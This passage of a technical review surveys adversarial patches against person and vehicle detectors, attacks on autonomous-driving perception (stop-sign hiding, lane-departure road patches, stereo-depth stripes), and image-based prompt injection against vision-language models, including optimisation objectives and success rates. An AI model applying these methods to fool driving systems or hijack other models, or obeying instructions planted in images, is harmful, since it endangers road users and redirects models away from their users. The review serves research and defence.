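Most of these patterns are garish enough for people to notice. In 2026, Yan, Zou and colleagues, in *Diff-NAT*, reviewed earlier attempts to disguise them. Some methods impose a fixed style, such as a cartoon. Others start from a chosen photograph and penalise departures from it. More recent ones use an image generator, a model that turns a list of random numbers z, called a *latent code*, into a realistic picture G(z). The attacker leaves the generator unchanged and searches for the code that gives the lowest detection score:

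z* = arg min_z L_obj(G(z))

The gradient passes back from the detector, through the picture and the generator, to the generator's input, z. Because the generator produces every candidate patch, one that starts as a picture of a dog usually still looks like an animal or some other real object.

This restriction limits the attack, because the strongest patch among pictures of dogs cannot be stronger than the strongest among all pictures. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that NAP, a natural-looking patch from 2021, was weaker than AdvPatch on all eight detectors tested. The table gives the AP that remained for five of these detectors, in digital tests of each patch against the detector used to compute it. It also includes two methods from 2026: Diff-NAT, which tries to make patches look natural, and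 TriPatch, which does not.

| Method | Looks natural | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | No | 5.7% | 13.9% | 8.7% | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| NAP | Yes | 12.1% | 34.9% | 10.0% | 22.6% | 42.5% |
| Diff-NAT | Yes | 4.4% | 22.9% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 32.0% |
| TriPatch | No | 0.9% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 18.9% | 28.4% |

The Diff-NAT figures come from a different paper, so comparisons with the other rows are only rough. They suggest that better search can recover much of the lost strength. Earlier methods searched within one category, such as dogs. Diff-NAT alternates between adjusting z and adjusting the word that names the category, so the picture can shift from a dog towards something else. It was stronger than AdvPatch on four of the five detectors, but weaker than TriPatch on four of the five.

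The choice of subject made a large difference when the category stayed fixed. Against YOLOv3, a patch that started as a dog left the detector with an AP of 24%, while one that started as a field of sunflowers left it with 60%. Natural-looking patches could also transfer poorly between detectors. A Diff-NAT patch computed on YOLOv2 left YOLOv3 with an AP of 51%.

The researchers measured how natural the patches looked by asking 45 people to choose the four most natural ones from a mixed set, and 34 people chose the Diff-NAT patch for YOLOv3. This survey compares the patches with each other, but doesn't show whether a passer-by would overlook a 40-centimetre patch on someone's chest. The researchers also tested printed patches on volunteers and showed the results in photographs, without giving success rates.

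### Transfer between detectors

A real attacker often doesn't know which detector a camera uses. In the digital T-shirt tests, a pattern computed for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other detector in only 10–13% of frames. Wu and colleagues found that patches transferred much better between detectors in digital photographs. Their table of average precision (AP) for people includes a plain grey patch as a control, since any patch covers part of the body.

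| Patch computed on | AP of YOLOv2 | AP of YOLOv3 | AP of Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 63.6% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Plain grey patch | 48.0% | 65.6% | 50.0% |
| YOLOv2 | 10.7% | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 20.0% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 22.6% | 40.2% | 23.5% |
| YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN | 17.5% | 39.0% | 23.2% |
| All three | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.2% |

The disagreement may come partly from the measures, because a patch can lower AP a lot without pushing every box below a fixed threshold. Wu and colleagues also optimised their patches on 10,000 varied photographs, while the T-shirt's training videos covered four scenes.

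In this comparison, the choice of detector used to compute a patch mattered more than the number of detectors. The patch computed on YOLOv2 alone did more damage to all three detectors than either of the patches computed on several detectors at once, which is the usual way to improve transfer. This was true even on YOLOv3, which had been used to optimise one of the combined patches but not the YOLOv2 patch. A crop from a Seurat painting that resembled the YOLOv2 patch did only about as much damage as plain grey.

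Wu and colleagues also tested printed posters and clothing. They report that physical conditions made the results very different from the digital ones, so these AP figures are weak evidence of how well a patch would transfer on a real shirt.

### Weighting the detectors

When an attacker averages the losses of several detectors, the optimiser can make progress by fooling the easy ones and neglecting the rest. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by letting the weights change during the optimisation:

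min_δ max_w Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ(δ) − (γ/2) ‖w − 1/N‖²

Lᵢ is the attack's loss on detector i, N is the number of detectors, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The maximisation shifts weight towards the detector that the pattern δ fools least, and the last term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. If γ is very large, the method simply minimises the plain average of the losses. The full objective also contains a smoothness penalty.

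When the optimisation weighted the two detectors equally, one shirt pattern fooled YOLOv2 in 60% of digital frames and Faster R-CNN in 32%. With adaptive weights, the rates were 53% and 47%. Patterns optimised for a single detector had reached 74% on YOLOv2 and 61% on Faster R-CNN, so targeting both lowered the success rate on each. These tests don't show that the pattern would transfer to an unfamiliar detector, because both detectors were used in the optimisation.

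Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, published in April, also used adaptive weights, but in the opposite direction. Their method, AdvAD, computes a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and updates each weight αₘ by

αₘ ← αₘ − η · ∂L/∂αₘ

where η is a small step. If L is the weighted sum of the detectors' losses, the gradient with respect to αₘ is simply the loss on detector m. The detector with the largest loss therefore loses the most weight, where the T-shirt method would have given it more. The paper's reason is to stop that detector from dominating the optimisation.

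AdvAD's data augmentation varies the training pictures with flips, small rotations, colour changes and random crops. It also blanks out random squares of the patch, so the attack can't depend on a few pixels.

In digital tests on MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, AdvAD reduced mean AP to 23.6% on YOLOv5 and 29.3% on Faster R-CNN. On SSD, the only detector that AdvAD had not used, mean AP was 32.1% with AdvAD, 37.5% with AdvPatch, which was computed on a version of YOLOv5, and 56.9% with a grey patch. AdvAD therefore transferred better than AdvPatch, but only by about five points and to a single new detector.

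Tests that removed one component at a time do not support the emphasis on adaptive weights. Without these weights, mean AP rose by less than 0.4 points on every detector. Removing the random blanking raised it by 1.0 point on SSD. Removing the smoothness penalty had its largest effect on Faster R-CNN, where mean AP rose from 29.3% to 37.8%. Some components that helped on the detectors used in the optimisation did not help on SSD, which was not used. There, the attack became slightly stronger without the smoothness penalty, and stronger still without the classification term.

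The researchers also placed AdvAD patches on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed patches on vehicles and people. They report high success in the physical tests but support this only with example pictures, without success rates.

### Attacking several parts of the detector

TriPatch, also from April 2026, tries to disrupt more than the confidence scores. Yan and colleagues gave it a loss with four parts:

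L = λ₁ L_det + λ₂ L_IoU + λ₃ L_NMS + λ₄ L_app

L_det is the average confidence of the boxes still classified as a person. L_IoU penalises confident boxes that line up well with the real person, which pushes the boxes out of place. L_NMS penalises pairs of confident boxes that overlap, and L_app keeps the patch's brightness, contrast and smoothness within a suitable range. The λ values set the weight of each term.

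The paper's explanation of L_NMS is partly inconsistent with the formula. It describes the term as encouraging boxes either to spread out or to overlap so much that they suppress each other. But the penalty grows with overlap, so minimising it can only spread the boxes out or lower their confidence. NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box in an overlapping group, so disrupting it can't hide a person unless the confidence falls as well. In the paper's tests, removing any of the first three parts weakened the attack. L_NMS may help mainly because it multiplies the overlap by the confidence of both boxes, so lowering their confidence also reduces the penalty.

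In digital tests, the patches worked well against the detectors used to compute them, as the comparison with AdvPatch and NAP shows. The paper also tested transfer between every pairing of eight detectors. Its text and table are inconsistent about which detectors were the sources and which were the victims, so it is unclear which patches transferred best. On either reading, the victim's mean AP never exceeded 45%. The transfer table has no grey or random patch as a control, so some of the drop in AP may come simply from covering the body.

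In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera and at angles of −30°, 0° and 30°, with 20 trials for each combination. The paper describes the attack as strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera. It treats 1.5 metres as long range for surveillance, although a camera above a street or in a car park is usually much further away.

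### Cars seen from above

The patch placement that works best in a digital test may not work best outdoors. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead pictures. One design was a sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The other used three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long, so a driver could park in the pattern without altering the car. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital part of this work with new patches.

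Both papers measure the fall in the detector's objectness score. In the digital tests, where the same picture is available with and without the patch, they use the *average objectness reduction rate* (AORR):

AORR = average over all detected cars of (s − ŝ) / s

Here s is a car's score without the patch and ŝ its score with the patch. A fall from 0.90 to 0.18 is a reduction of 80%. Outdoors, the light and the camera position change between recordings, so the researchers could not match individual frames. They used the *objectness score ratio* (OSR) instead:

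OSR = average score in frames with the patch / average score in frames without it

A higher AORR or a lower OSR means a stronger attack. An OSR of 0.25 means the average score fell by 75%.

| Placement | Digital AORR, Woo and Lee | Digital AORR, Du and colleagues | Outdoor OSR, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.6% | 71.2% | 0.197–0.343 |
| Around the car | 85.5% | 81.4% | 0.429 and 0.748 |

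The digital and outdoor figures come from the same street, and the outdoor camera was about 40 metres up. The roof patch lowered the average score by 66–80% outdoors, close to its digital result. The strips lowered it by more than 80% in the digital tests, but outdoors by 57% on one car and 25% on the other. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car and the surrounding ground, while a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible. Neither paper tested this explanation.

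Woo and Lee also present outdoor results, but their scores and frame counts are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite in the table's caption. The patch that scored 85.5% was therefore apparently not the one tested on the street. Both sets of digital results still favour the strips, and the 2021 paper alone shows the reversal.

The evidence for the roof patch is weaker in other conditions. In a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres, its OSR was 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 on three different cars. The strips were tested outdoors on only two cars, both parked in the sun.

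A lower score also doesn't guarantee that the detector misses the car. If the threshold is 0.5, a score that falls by 40% from 0.95 to 0.57 still counts as a detection. Du and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalised detection rate, which is the share of frames in which the detector found the car with the patch divided by the share in which it found the car without the patch. The digital ranking depended on the measure used. By mean AP, which Woo and Lee reported in their digital tests, the roof patch was already slightly stronger, leaving 6.0% against 7.5% for the strips.

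The same problem affects their advice on simulated weather. They conclude that adding rain, fog or snow during the optimisation doesn't help, because it lowered AORR for every placement. But it also lowered mean AP for every placement (from 7.5% to 4.9% for the strips), so the attack became stronger by that measure.

Their test of the smoothness penalty gave a clearer result. Without the penalty, the strips had an AORR of 33%. A moderate penalty raised this to about 80%, but a very strong one raised it only to 47%. These were digital tests, so the benefit can't come from better printing. Wu and colleagues suggest that some pixels hardly affect the result when software shrinks a detailed patch to fit a picture, and that a small smoothness penalty makes the optimiser adjust those pixels too.

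### Privacy and security

Yan and colleagues present Diff-NAT as a way to protect privacy. Cameras in public places increasingly detect pedestrians and match the same person across views, which can reveal sensitive information about people who never consented. A printed patch would let someone avoid this without the camera operator's cooperation.

The main objection is that the wearer can't tell whether the patch is working. The strongest results require access to the detector, which the operator can replace at any time. The T-shirt failed in 43% of frames even against the detector it was designed for. If the detector misses the wearer, a person can still watch the recording, or the operator can run another detector on it later.

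Thys and colleagues make the security argument against such patches, which is that an intruder could hold one up to get past a camera guarding a building. The patch works the same way whatever the reason for wearing it. One reply is that the intruder faces the same practical problems as the person seeking privacy, and a guard looking at the screen would still see the intruder. Publishing the attacks also helps defenders. Thys and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets rarely contain pictures designed to fool a model, so a model can score well and still have this weakness. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures, also needs strong attacks.

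Cars also use person detectors, and a car that misses a pedestrian for a second or two may brake too late. Avoiding surveillance is harder, because the camera has to miss the person in almost every frame. A shirt could therefore be too unreliable to protect its wearer's privacy and still put them in danger near a road. None of these studies measured whether a real car would fail to brake.

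## Attacks on driving systems and what reaches the vehicle

In a conventional driving system, the detector's output passes through several other programs before the car brakes or steers. These programs can correct a mistake in one frame and sometimes in many frames.

### From a frame to a manoeuvre

A *tracker* links detections of the same object from frame to frame. It starts a record only after several consecutive detections and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report that Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, requires four detections to start a record and six misses to delete it. At 20 frames a second, an attacker would have to hide a sign continuously for 0.3 seconds to erase it from Apollo's tracker. A research tracker they cite requires 40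 misses, or two seconds, during which a car at 35 miles per hour travels 31 metres.

Some cars also keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. Radar and laser scanners can confirm that something solid is ahead, but they are little use for reading a speed limit. A planner then selects the car's next action, and a controller turns it into braking and steering within the car's physical limits.

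One of those limits is the braking distance. A car moving at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 35 miles per hour, or 15.6 metres per second, braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 20 metres. To make this car run a stop sign, an attacker has to ensure that the tracker has no record of the sign when the car is 20 metres away, because a car that detects the sign later than that cannot stop in time.

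### Stop signs in simulation

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published hiding attacks meet this condition. They printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance ranges. They then used these detection rates to simulate a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. They ran each of five combinations of attack and detector ten times at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The car stopped for the sign in every run, although the attacks' success rates, measured at the detector's output, were as high as 71.2%.

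The 71.2% score for RP₂, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, against YOLOv2 also overstates the attack's effect, because it is a plain average over nine distance ranges and YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres either. An unaltered stop sign would score 66% by the same measure. Another attack, against YOLOv3, failed because the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 miles per hour has to brake.

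The researchers traced part of the problem to the way attackers use EOT. Earlier attacks sampled all sign sizes equally often, but a camera on a moving car captures far more frames of a sign when it is distant and looks small than when it is close. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide grows from 25 to 50 pixels as the car drives from 30 to 15 metres away, then by another 25 pixels in the next 5 metres. At constant speed, the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s².

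They therefore sampled sizes in this proportion, and only from the distances that affect whether the car stops. In the six combinations of attack, detector and speed they report, the redesigned attacks raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line from zero to between 10% and 100%, averaging about 70%. The original zero also depended on the car's settings. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, a car at 35 miles per hour needs 36 metres to stop. When the researchers combined this braking with a tracker that deletes a sign after five missed detections, one of the original attacks succeeded in 50% of runs.

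Hiding a pedestrian was easier. The simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt in 47% of runs on average, and in 82% after the redesign. These patches were pasted into real footage, not printed, so the collision rates are only weak evidence of how well a real shirt would work.

### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The team used three attacks that had already transferred between academic models: RP₂, SIB (by Zhao and colleagues) and FTE (from 2022). They computed each attack on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of car-sign pair, attack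 and model.

The researchers drove each car past the printed signs three times per combination, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have, regardless of how the car braked.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Pairs fooled, computed on YOLOv5 | Pairs fooled, computed on Faster R-CNN |
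|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two worked in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both types of sign, but neither attack hid the speed limit sign from the same car. The published transfer rates predicted these results poorly. FTE had the highest published rate and had reportedly fooled a commercial car before, but it failed every time.

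Each combination was run only three times, and three failures are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%. The cars drove at only 5 miles per hour, the speed limit on the roof, so they took 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour they would have taken less than four seconds, with far fewer chances to detect the sign. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all of each brand's sales after testing only one model per brand.

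### Sign memory

To investigate the failures, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds. A tracker typically keeps an object for three seconds at most, so these cars apparently stored the sign's position until they passed it.

A single detection can be enough for the car to memorise a sign, which makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to memorise a sign. A hiding attack has to work all ten times, so if it works 90% of the time at each, it succeeds overall 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. An appearing attack has to work only once, so if it works 10% of the time at each, it succeeds overall 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time.

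In real frames, an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next, because the print stays the same and the light changes little during one approach. In the extreme case, where the attack works either at all ten moments or at none, the hiding attack succeeds on 90% of approaches and the appearing attack on 10%. With weaker correlation, if the light helps the hiding attack on half of all approaches, it might work 98% of the time at each moment on those and 82% on the others. Its average at each moment is still 90%, but it succeeds overall on 48% of approaches. The matching appearing attack, with rates of 2% and 18%, succeeds on 52%.

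The researchers turned the independent version into two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

Here d is the distance at which the model can first detect a clean sign. This distance is divided into n equal stretches, and fᵢ is the attack's success rate per frame in stretch i. v is the car's speed, and t is the time the car needs to memorise a sign. The car travels vt metres in that time, so each stretch contains d/(nvt) chances to memorise the sign.

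The results depend heavily on t, and the tests showed only that t is one second or less. Over 30 metres at 30 miles per hour, a car has about two chances if t is one second and about 45 if t is a twentieth of a second. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would score 79% in the first case and about 1% in the second. Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over this whole range of t and three speeds. The table gives their results for printed stop signs photographed outdoors.

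| Hiding attack | Per frame, white-box | SysHA, white-box | Per frame, six other models | SysHA, six other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over just one stretch of the approach to the sign. FTE worked in 88.9% of white-box frames within 5 metres of the sign but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. SIB's appearing attack had a SysAA of 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% on the other models, far higher than its hiding attack scored. Because frames are not independent, SysHA probably understates the success of hiding attacks and SysAA overstates that of appearing attacks, so the true gap may be smaller.

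Sign memory also doesn't explain every failed attack on the commercial cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and both successful attacks fooled a car that had it. Many of the attacks may have failed because they transferred badly to a model they were not designed for.

### Attacks that fooled commercial sign recognition

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, had a much higher success rate on a production car, but they screened their signs first. They added grey patterns to speed limit signs so that a classifier would read a different limit, and displayed about 1,500 of these signs on a television. A camera photographed the screen from different angles and distances, and a second classifier labelled the photographs. They kept about 100 signs that fooled this classifier in more than 90%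 of the positions where it recognised the clean version, then chose a smaller set by hand and printed it.

The researchers drove the car around a test track at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour and read the speed limits it recognised from its internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs did so on almost every lap. Some froze the system for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a success. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored a sign, although that would be a success in a hiding attack. The 40% therefore can't be compared directly with the 6.67% in the later tests. It is also a poor guide to how well an average adversarial sign works, but an attacker who can test signs on the right model of car needs only one that works.

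More recent results fit the idea that appearing attacks have an advantage. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used a text-to-image model to make pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that detectors identify as traffic signs. They report a 97% success rate with two types of sign on two commercial recognition systems. In a separate simulation, their attack caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while earlier attacks never did.

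An appearing attack can still fail after fooling the detector. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) used patches on pedestrians' T-shirts to make a car detect stop signs. Several patches made the model output false stop signs at a high rate, but the car did not stop. The paper leaves the reason to future work.

### One patch with several goals

An ordinary patch affects every car that sees it, which makes it easier to discover. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, designed a printed patch that changes its effect when something else in the scene changes. If x′ is a sign with the patch on it and c is the trigger, the attacker looks for a patch that satisfies

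f(x′) = y₁ and f(x′ ⊕ c) = y₂

where f is the model, ⊕ adds the trigger to the scene, and y₁ and y₂ are two different outputs. In one example, the model detects a stop sign normally, misses it under a green light and labels it "no passing" when a traffic cone stands nearby. The cone can have this effect without touching the patch because a model's output for one object also depends on other parts of the image.

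The program optimises the same pixels for every condition, so each extra goal makes a suitable patch harder to find. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on sign recognition, depth estimation and other tasks, and on an unmanned ground vehicle. Sign memory would limit its use for hiding signs from cars, because the attacker would have to turn on the light before the car came close enough to detect the sign.

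### Steering a car out of its lane

A lane-keeping system corrects its steering continuously, so small errors can add up. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) exploited this with a patch on the road surface. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that detects lane lines, plans a path between them and steers along it.

Fooling the system on a single camera frame has almost no effect on the car's path. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 45 miles per hour even a large error moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame. To push the car out of a motorway lane, an attack has to move it 0.735 metres within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react. This is possible only if the errors in successive frames keep steering the car in the same direction.

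The car's movement also changes what the camera sees next, so Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict each new camera view during the optimisation. The final steering calculation has no usable gradient, so they optimised the patch to bend the detected lane lines. They used only shades of grey darker than the real lane markings, so that the pattern would resemble dirt.

They tested the attack digitally on 80 scenarios from recorded drives. It pushed the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of them, in 0.9 seconds or less on average. In a comparison by patch length, a 12-metre patch succeeded in 66% of scenarios and a 36-metre patch in all of them. Patches of the same lengths optimised with ordinary EOT, without the motion model, succeeded in 0% and 50% respectively.

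The researchers did not test the whole attack on a real road. They printed the patch only at 1:12 scale, where it made OpenPilot output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°. In a simulator, a patch 70 metres long made the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. For the real-car test, they replaced the output of the lane-detection model in a Toyota Camry with a recording from the simulator. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials.

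The test in the Camry shows that other safety features may not correct a steering error in time. The lane departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane model that the attack had fooled. The collision warning came on in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, but automatic braking never activated. But the obstacles were cardboard, so the test doesn't show how the braking system would have reacted to a truck.

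Some newer systems use a single learned model to turn camera images into driving decisions, and some of these also read text. *Beyond Crash* (2026) attacked two learned driving agents with patches displayed on the back of a car in front. The attacker's car estimates the victim's position and changes the patch to steer the victim along a chosen route. The patch stays in view as long as the victim follows, so its effect can build up over many frames, as with the road patch.

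### Stripes and stereo depth

A *stereo camera* estimates distance by comparing pictures from two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and the distance is

Z = fB/Δ

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and Δ the shift in pixels. To measure Δ, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. Repeating patterns make this ambiguous. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, B is 0.3 metres and a car is 15 metres away, so the correct shift is 20 pixels. If stripes on the car repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 25 pixels matches equally well and puts the car at 12 metres. A shift of 15 pixels puts it at 20 metres.

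University of Florida researchers exploited this weakness on a real vehicle, according to the university's announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same problem in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A striped fence could also cause it, without any attacker. The announcement gives no success rates, and the researchers will present the study in November.

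Printed patterns may be less reliable than this suggests. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that repeating an optimised texture misled stereo depth estimation in digital images but worked poorly as a physical patch, so they also optimised the gaps between the repeated elements. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) used a printed texture that covers a whole object and blends the object's estimated depth into the background. In a full perception system, this led to missed obstacles, the opposite error to the false obstacle in Florida, and to faulty path planning.

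## How an image can carry instructions to a vision-language model

A patch on a road sign can make a driving system misread the scene and act on the mistake. A vision-language model (VLM) takes requests as well as images, so an image can also change which task it carries out. This is possible because its language model receives the picture and the user's words in the same form.

### From pixels to tokens

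LLaVA, an open VLM that many of the early attacks targeted, combines two pretrained networks, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. Like other vision transformers, it turns each tile of the picture into a list of numbers, or vector. The language model turns each fragment of the user's text into a vector too. The image and text vectors differ in length and meaning, so LLaVA multiplies the image vectors by a learned matrix that converts them into the kind the language model uses.

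Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the whole model as

output = D(E(text) ‖ V(image))

E turns the text into vectors, V does the same for the image (including the conversion), and D is the rest of the language model. The symbol ‖ joins the two sets of vectors end to end. If the image becomes 256 vectors and the user's question has 10 tokens, D receives a sequence of 266 vectors, and every word of the answer can depend on all of them through attention.

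Nothing in this row marks the first ten vectors as a request and the other 256 as material to examine. The model can probably distinguish image vectors from text vectors, because the two tend to lie in different regions, a separation known as the *modality gap*. But a useful model can't ignore every instruction that comes from a picture, because people photograph worksheets and ask a chatbot to do the exercises. Markers separate the user's turns from the chatbot's, but an uploaded picture normally sits inside the user's turn, even if a stranger made it. The model has to learn from its training when to treat a picture's content as a request.

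Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this exposes even a chatbot with no internet access. The attacker can put the picture on a website or in an email, and an unsuspecting user copies it into the chat and asks about it.

### Labels that change the answer

The simplest way to use this channel is to write words in the picture. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such *typographic attacks* on CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They photographed several common objects after sticking handwritten labels with the wrong names on them, and the labels often changed CLIP's classification.

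CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a set of candidate descriptions. Leaving out some details, the score for each description is

score = xᵀWz / (‖x‖ ‖z‖)

where x is the vector for the picture, z the vector for the description and W a matrix of learned weights. The description with the highest score wins. Goh and colleagues found that many entries of x respond to a concept in any form. One of them, for instance, has a high value for photographs of Spider-Man, for drawings of him and for the written word "spider". The word "pizza" in a picture therefore raises some of the same entries as a pizza would, and these raise the score for "pizza".

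To test this on more pictures, the researchers digitally overlaid words on ImageNet photographs. In one example, the model correctly ranked "Chihuahua" first for a photograph of a chihuahua, at 17.5%. With the word "pizza" overlaid eight times, "pizza" scored 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. Symbols that don't name the target can also work. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, dollar signs could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

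Goh and colleagues describe typographic attacks as weaker than the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues in one respect, because they work only on models that have learned to connect written words with things. The researchers found no case in which CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. They also describe the attacks as stronger, because an attacker needs only a pen and can work without computation or access to the model.

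### Written instructions in photographs

CLIP can only match pictures with descriptions, so a written instruction affects it no more than any other words. A VLM that can read the instruction can also carry it out. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues added readable instructions to pictures in 2023, the attack failed on both models they tried, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They expected that it might work on models trained to read text in images.

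In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (March 2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues tested 12 wordings of an instruction on GPT-4-turbo. They digitally wrote each one on everyday photographs and counted a success if the model produced the attacker's text instead of describing the picture. With large, brightly coloured writing, success rates ranged from 73% to 100%. The two wordings that worked every time both relied on repetition.

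The attack succeeded much less often when the writing was less conspicuous. The researchers tested the eight wordings that had worked at least 90% of the time at five smaller sizes, with 800 attempts at each size. No attempts succeeded at the smallest size, and 303 (38%) succeeded at the largest of the five. The researchers also tried several ways of matching the colour of the writing to the background.

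| Colour of the writing | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Each letter close to the background behind it, in one area | 19% |
| The same, spread over several areas | 25% |
| Each pixel blended with the pixel beneath it | 10% |
| One colour throughout, close to the average of a plain area | 41% |
| The same, with added wording about the objects in the picture | 64% |

The 64% is therefore the best result of many combinations. The last two rows differ only in wording, so the extra success came from how the model responded to the text, not from how well the text stood out. Nagaraja and colleagues call the writing nearly invisible, but their evidence is example pictures and pixel measurements, which do not show how many people would notice it.

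The set-up also favoured the attacker. Each query was a picture with no text from a user, so the instruction written in the picture was the only request, and a model might reasonably assume that the sender wanted it carried out. The paper argues that the method should work on other models but tested only GPT-4-turbo. That model dates from 2023, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations, so the rates are poor evidence about current systems.

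Other studies included a competing task. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) wrote instructions on real objects such as whiteboards and photographed them. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) put readable instructions on the screens of computer-use agents.

### Pixels optimised for a chosen text

The second route, *optimised image injection*, needs no readable words. The attacker computes pixel values that make the model produce a chosen text, using the same tools as for a patch. In a common notation, Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, both look for the change δ that minimises

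L(δ) = −Σ_{c∈C} Σₖ log P(yₖ | c, x + δ, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here x is the original picture, C is a set of messages that a user might send with it, and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the text the attacker wants. P is the probability that the model assigns to the next token, given the user's message, the altered picture and the earlier tokens. The formula is the cross-entropy error that developers use to train language models. As in training, the program feeds the model the earlier tokens of the desired text at each step, even if the model would have written something else. This method, called *teacher forcing*, gives a useful gradient for the tenth token even while the model still gets the second one wrong.

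The objective closely resembles the one for the toaster sticker.

| | Toaster sticker | Optimised image injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker adjusts | Pixels of the patch p | A change δ to the whole picture, or the pixels of a patch |
| Target | One label ŷ | A sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, … |
| What the optimisation raises | Log probability of the label | Sum of the log probabilities of the tokens |
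| What it averages or sums over | Pictures, transformations, locations | Messages from the user |
| Limit on the change | Area | Area, a norm budget, or none |
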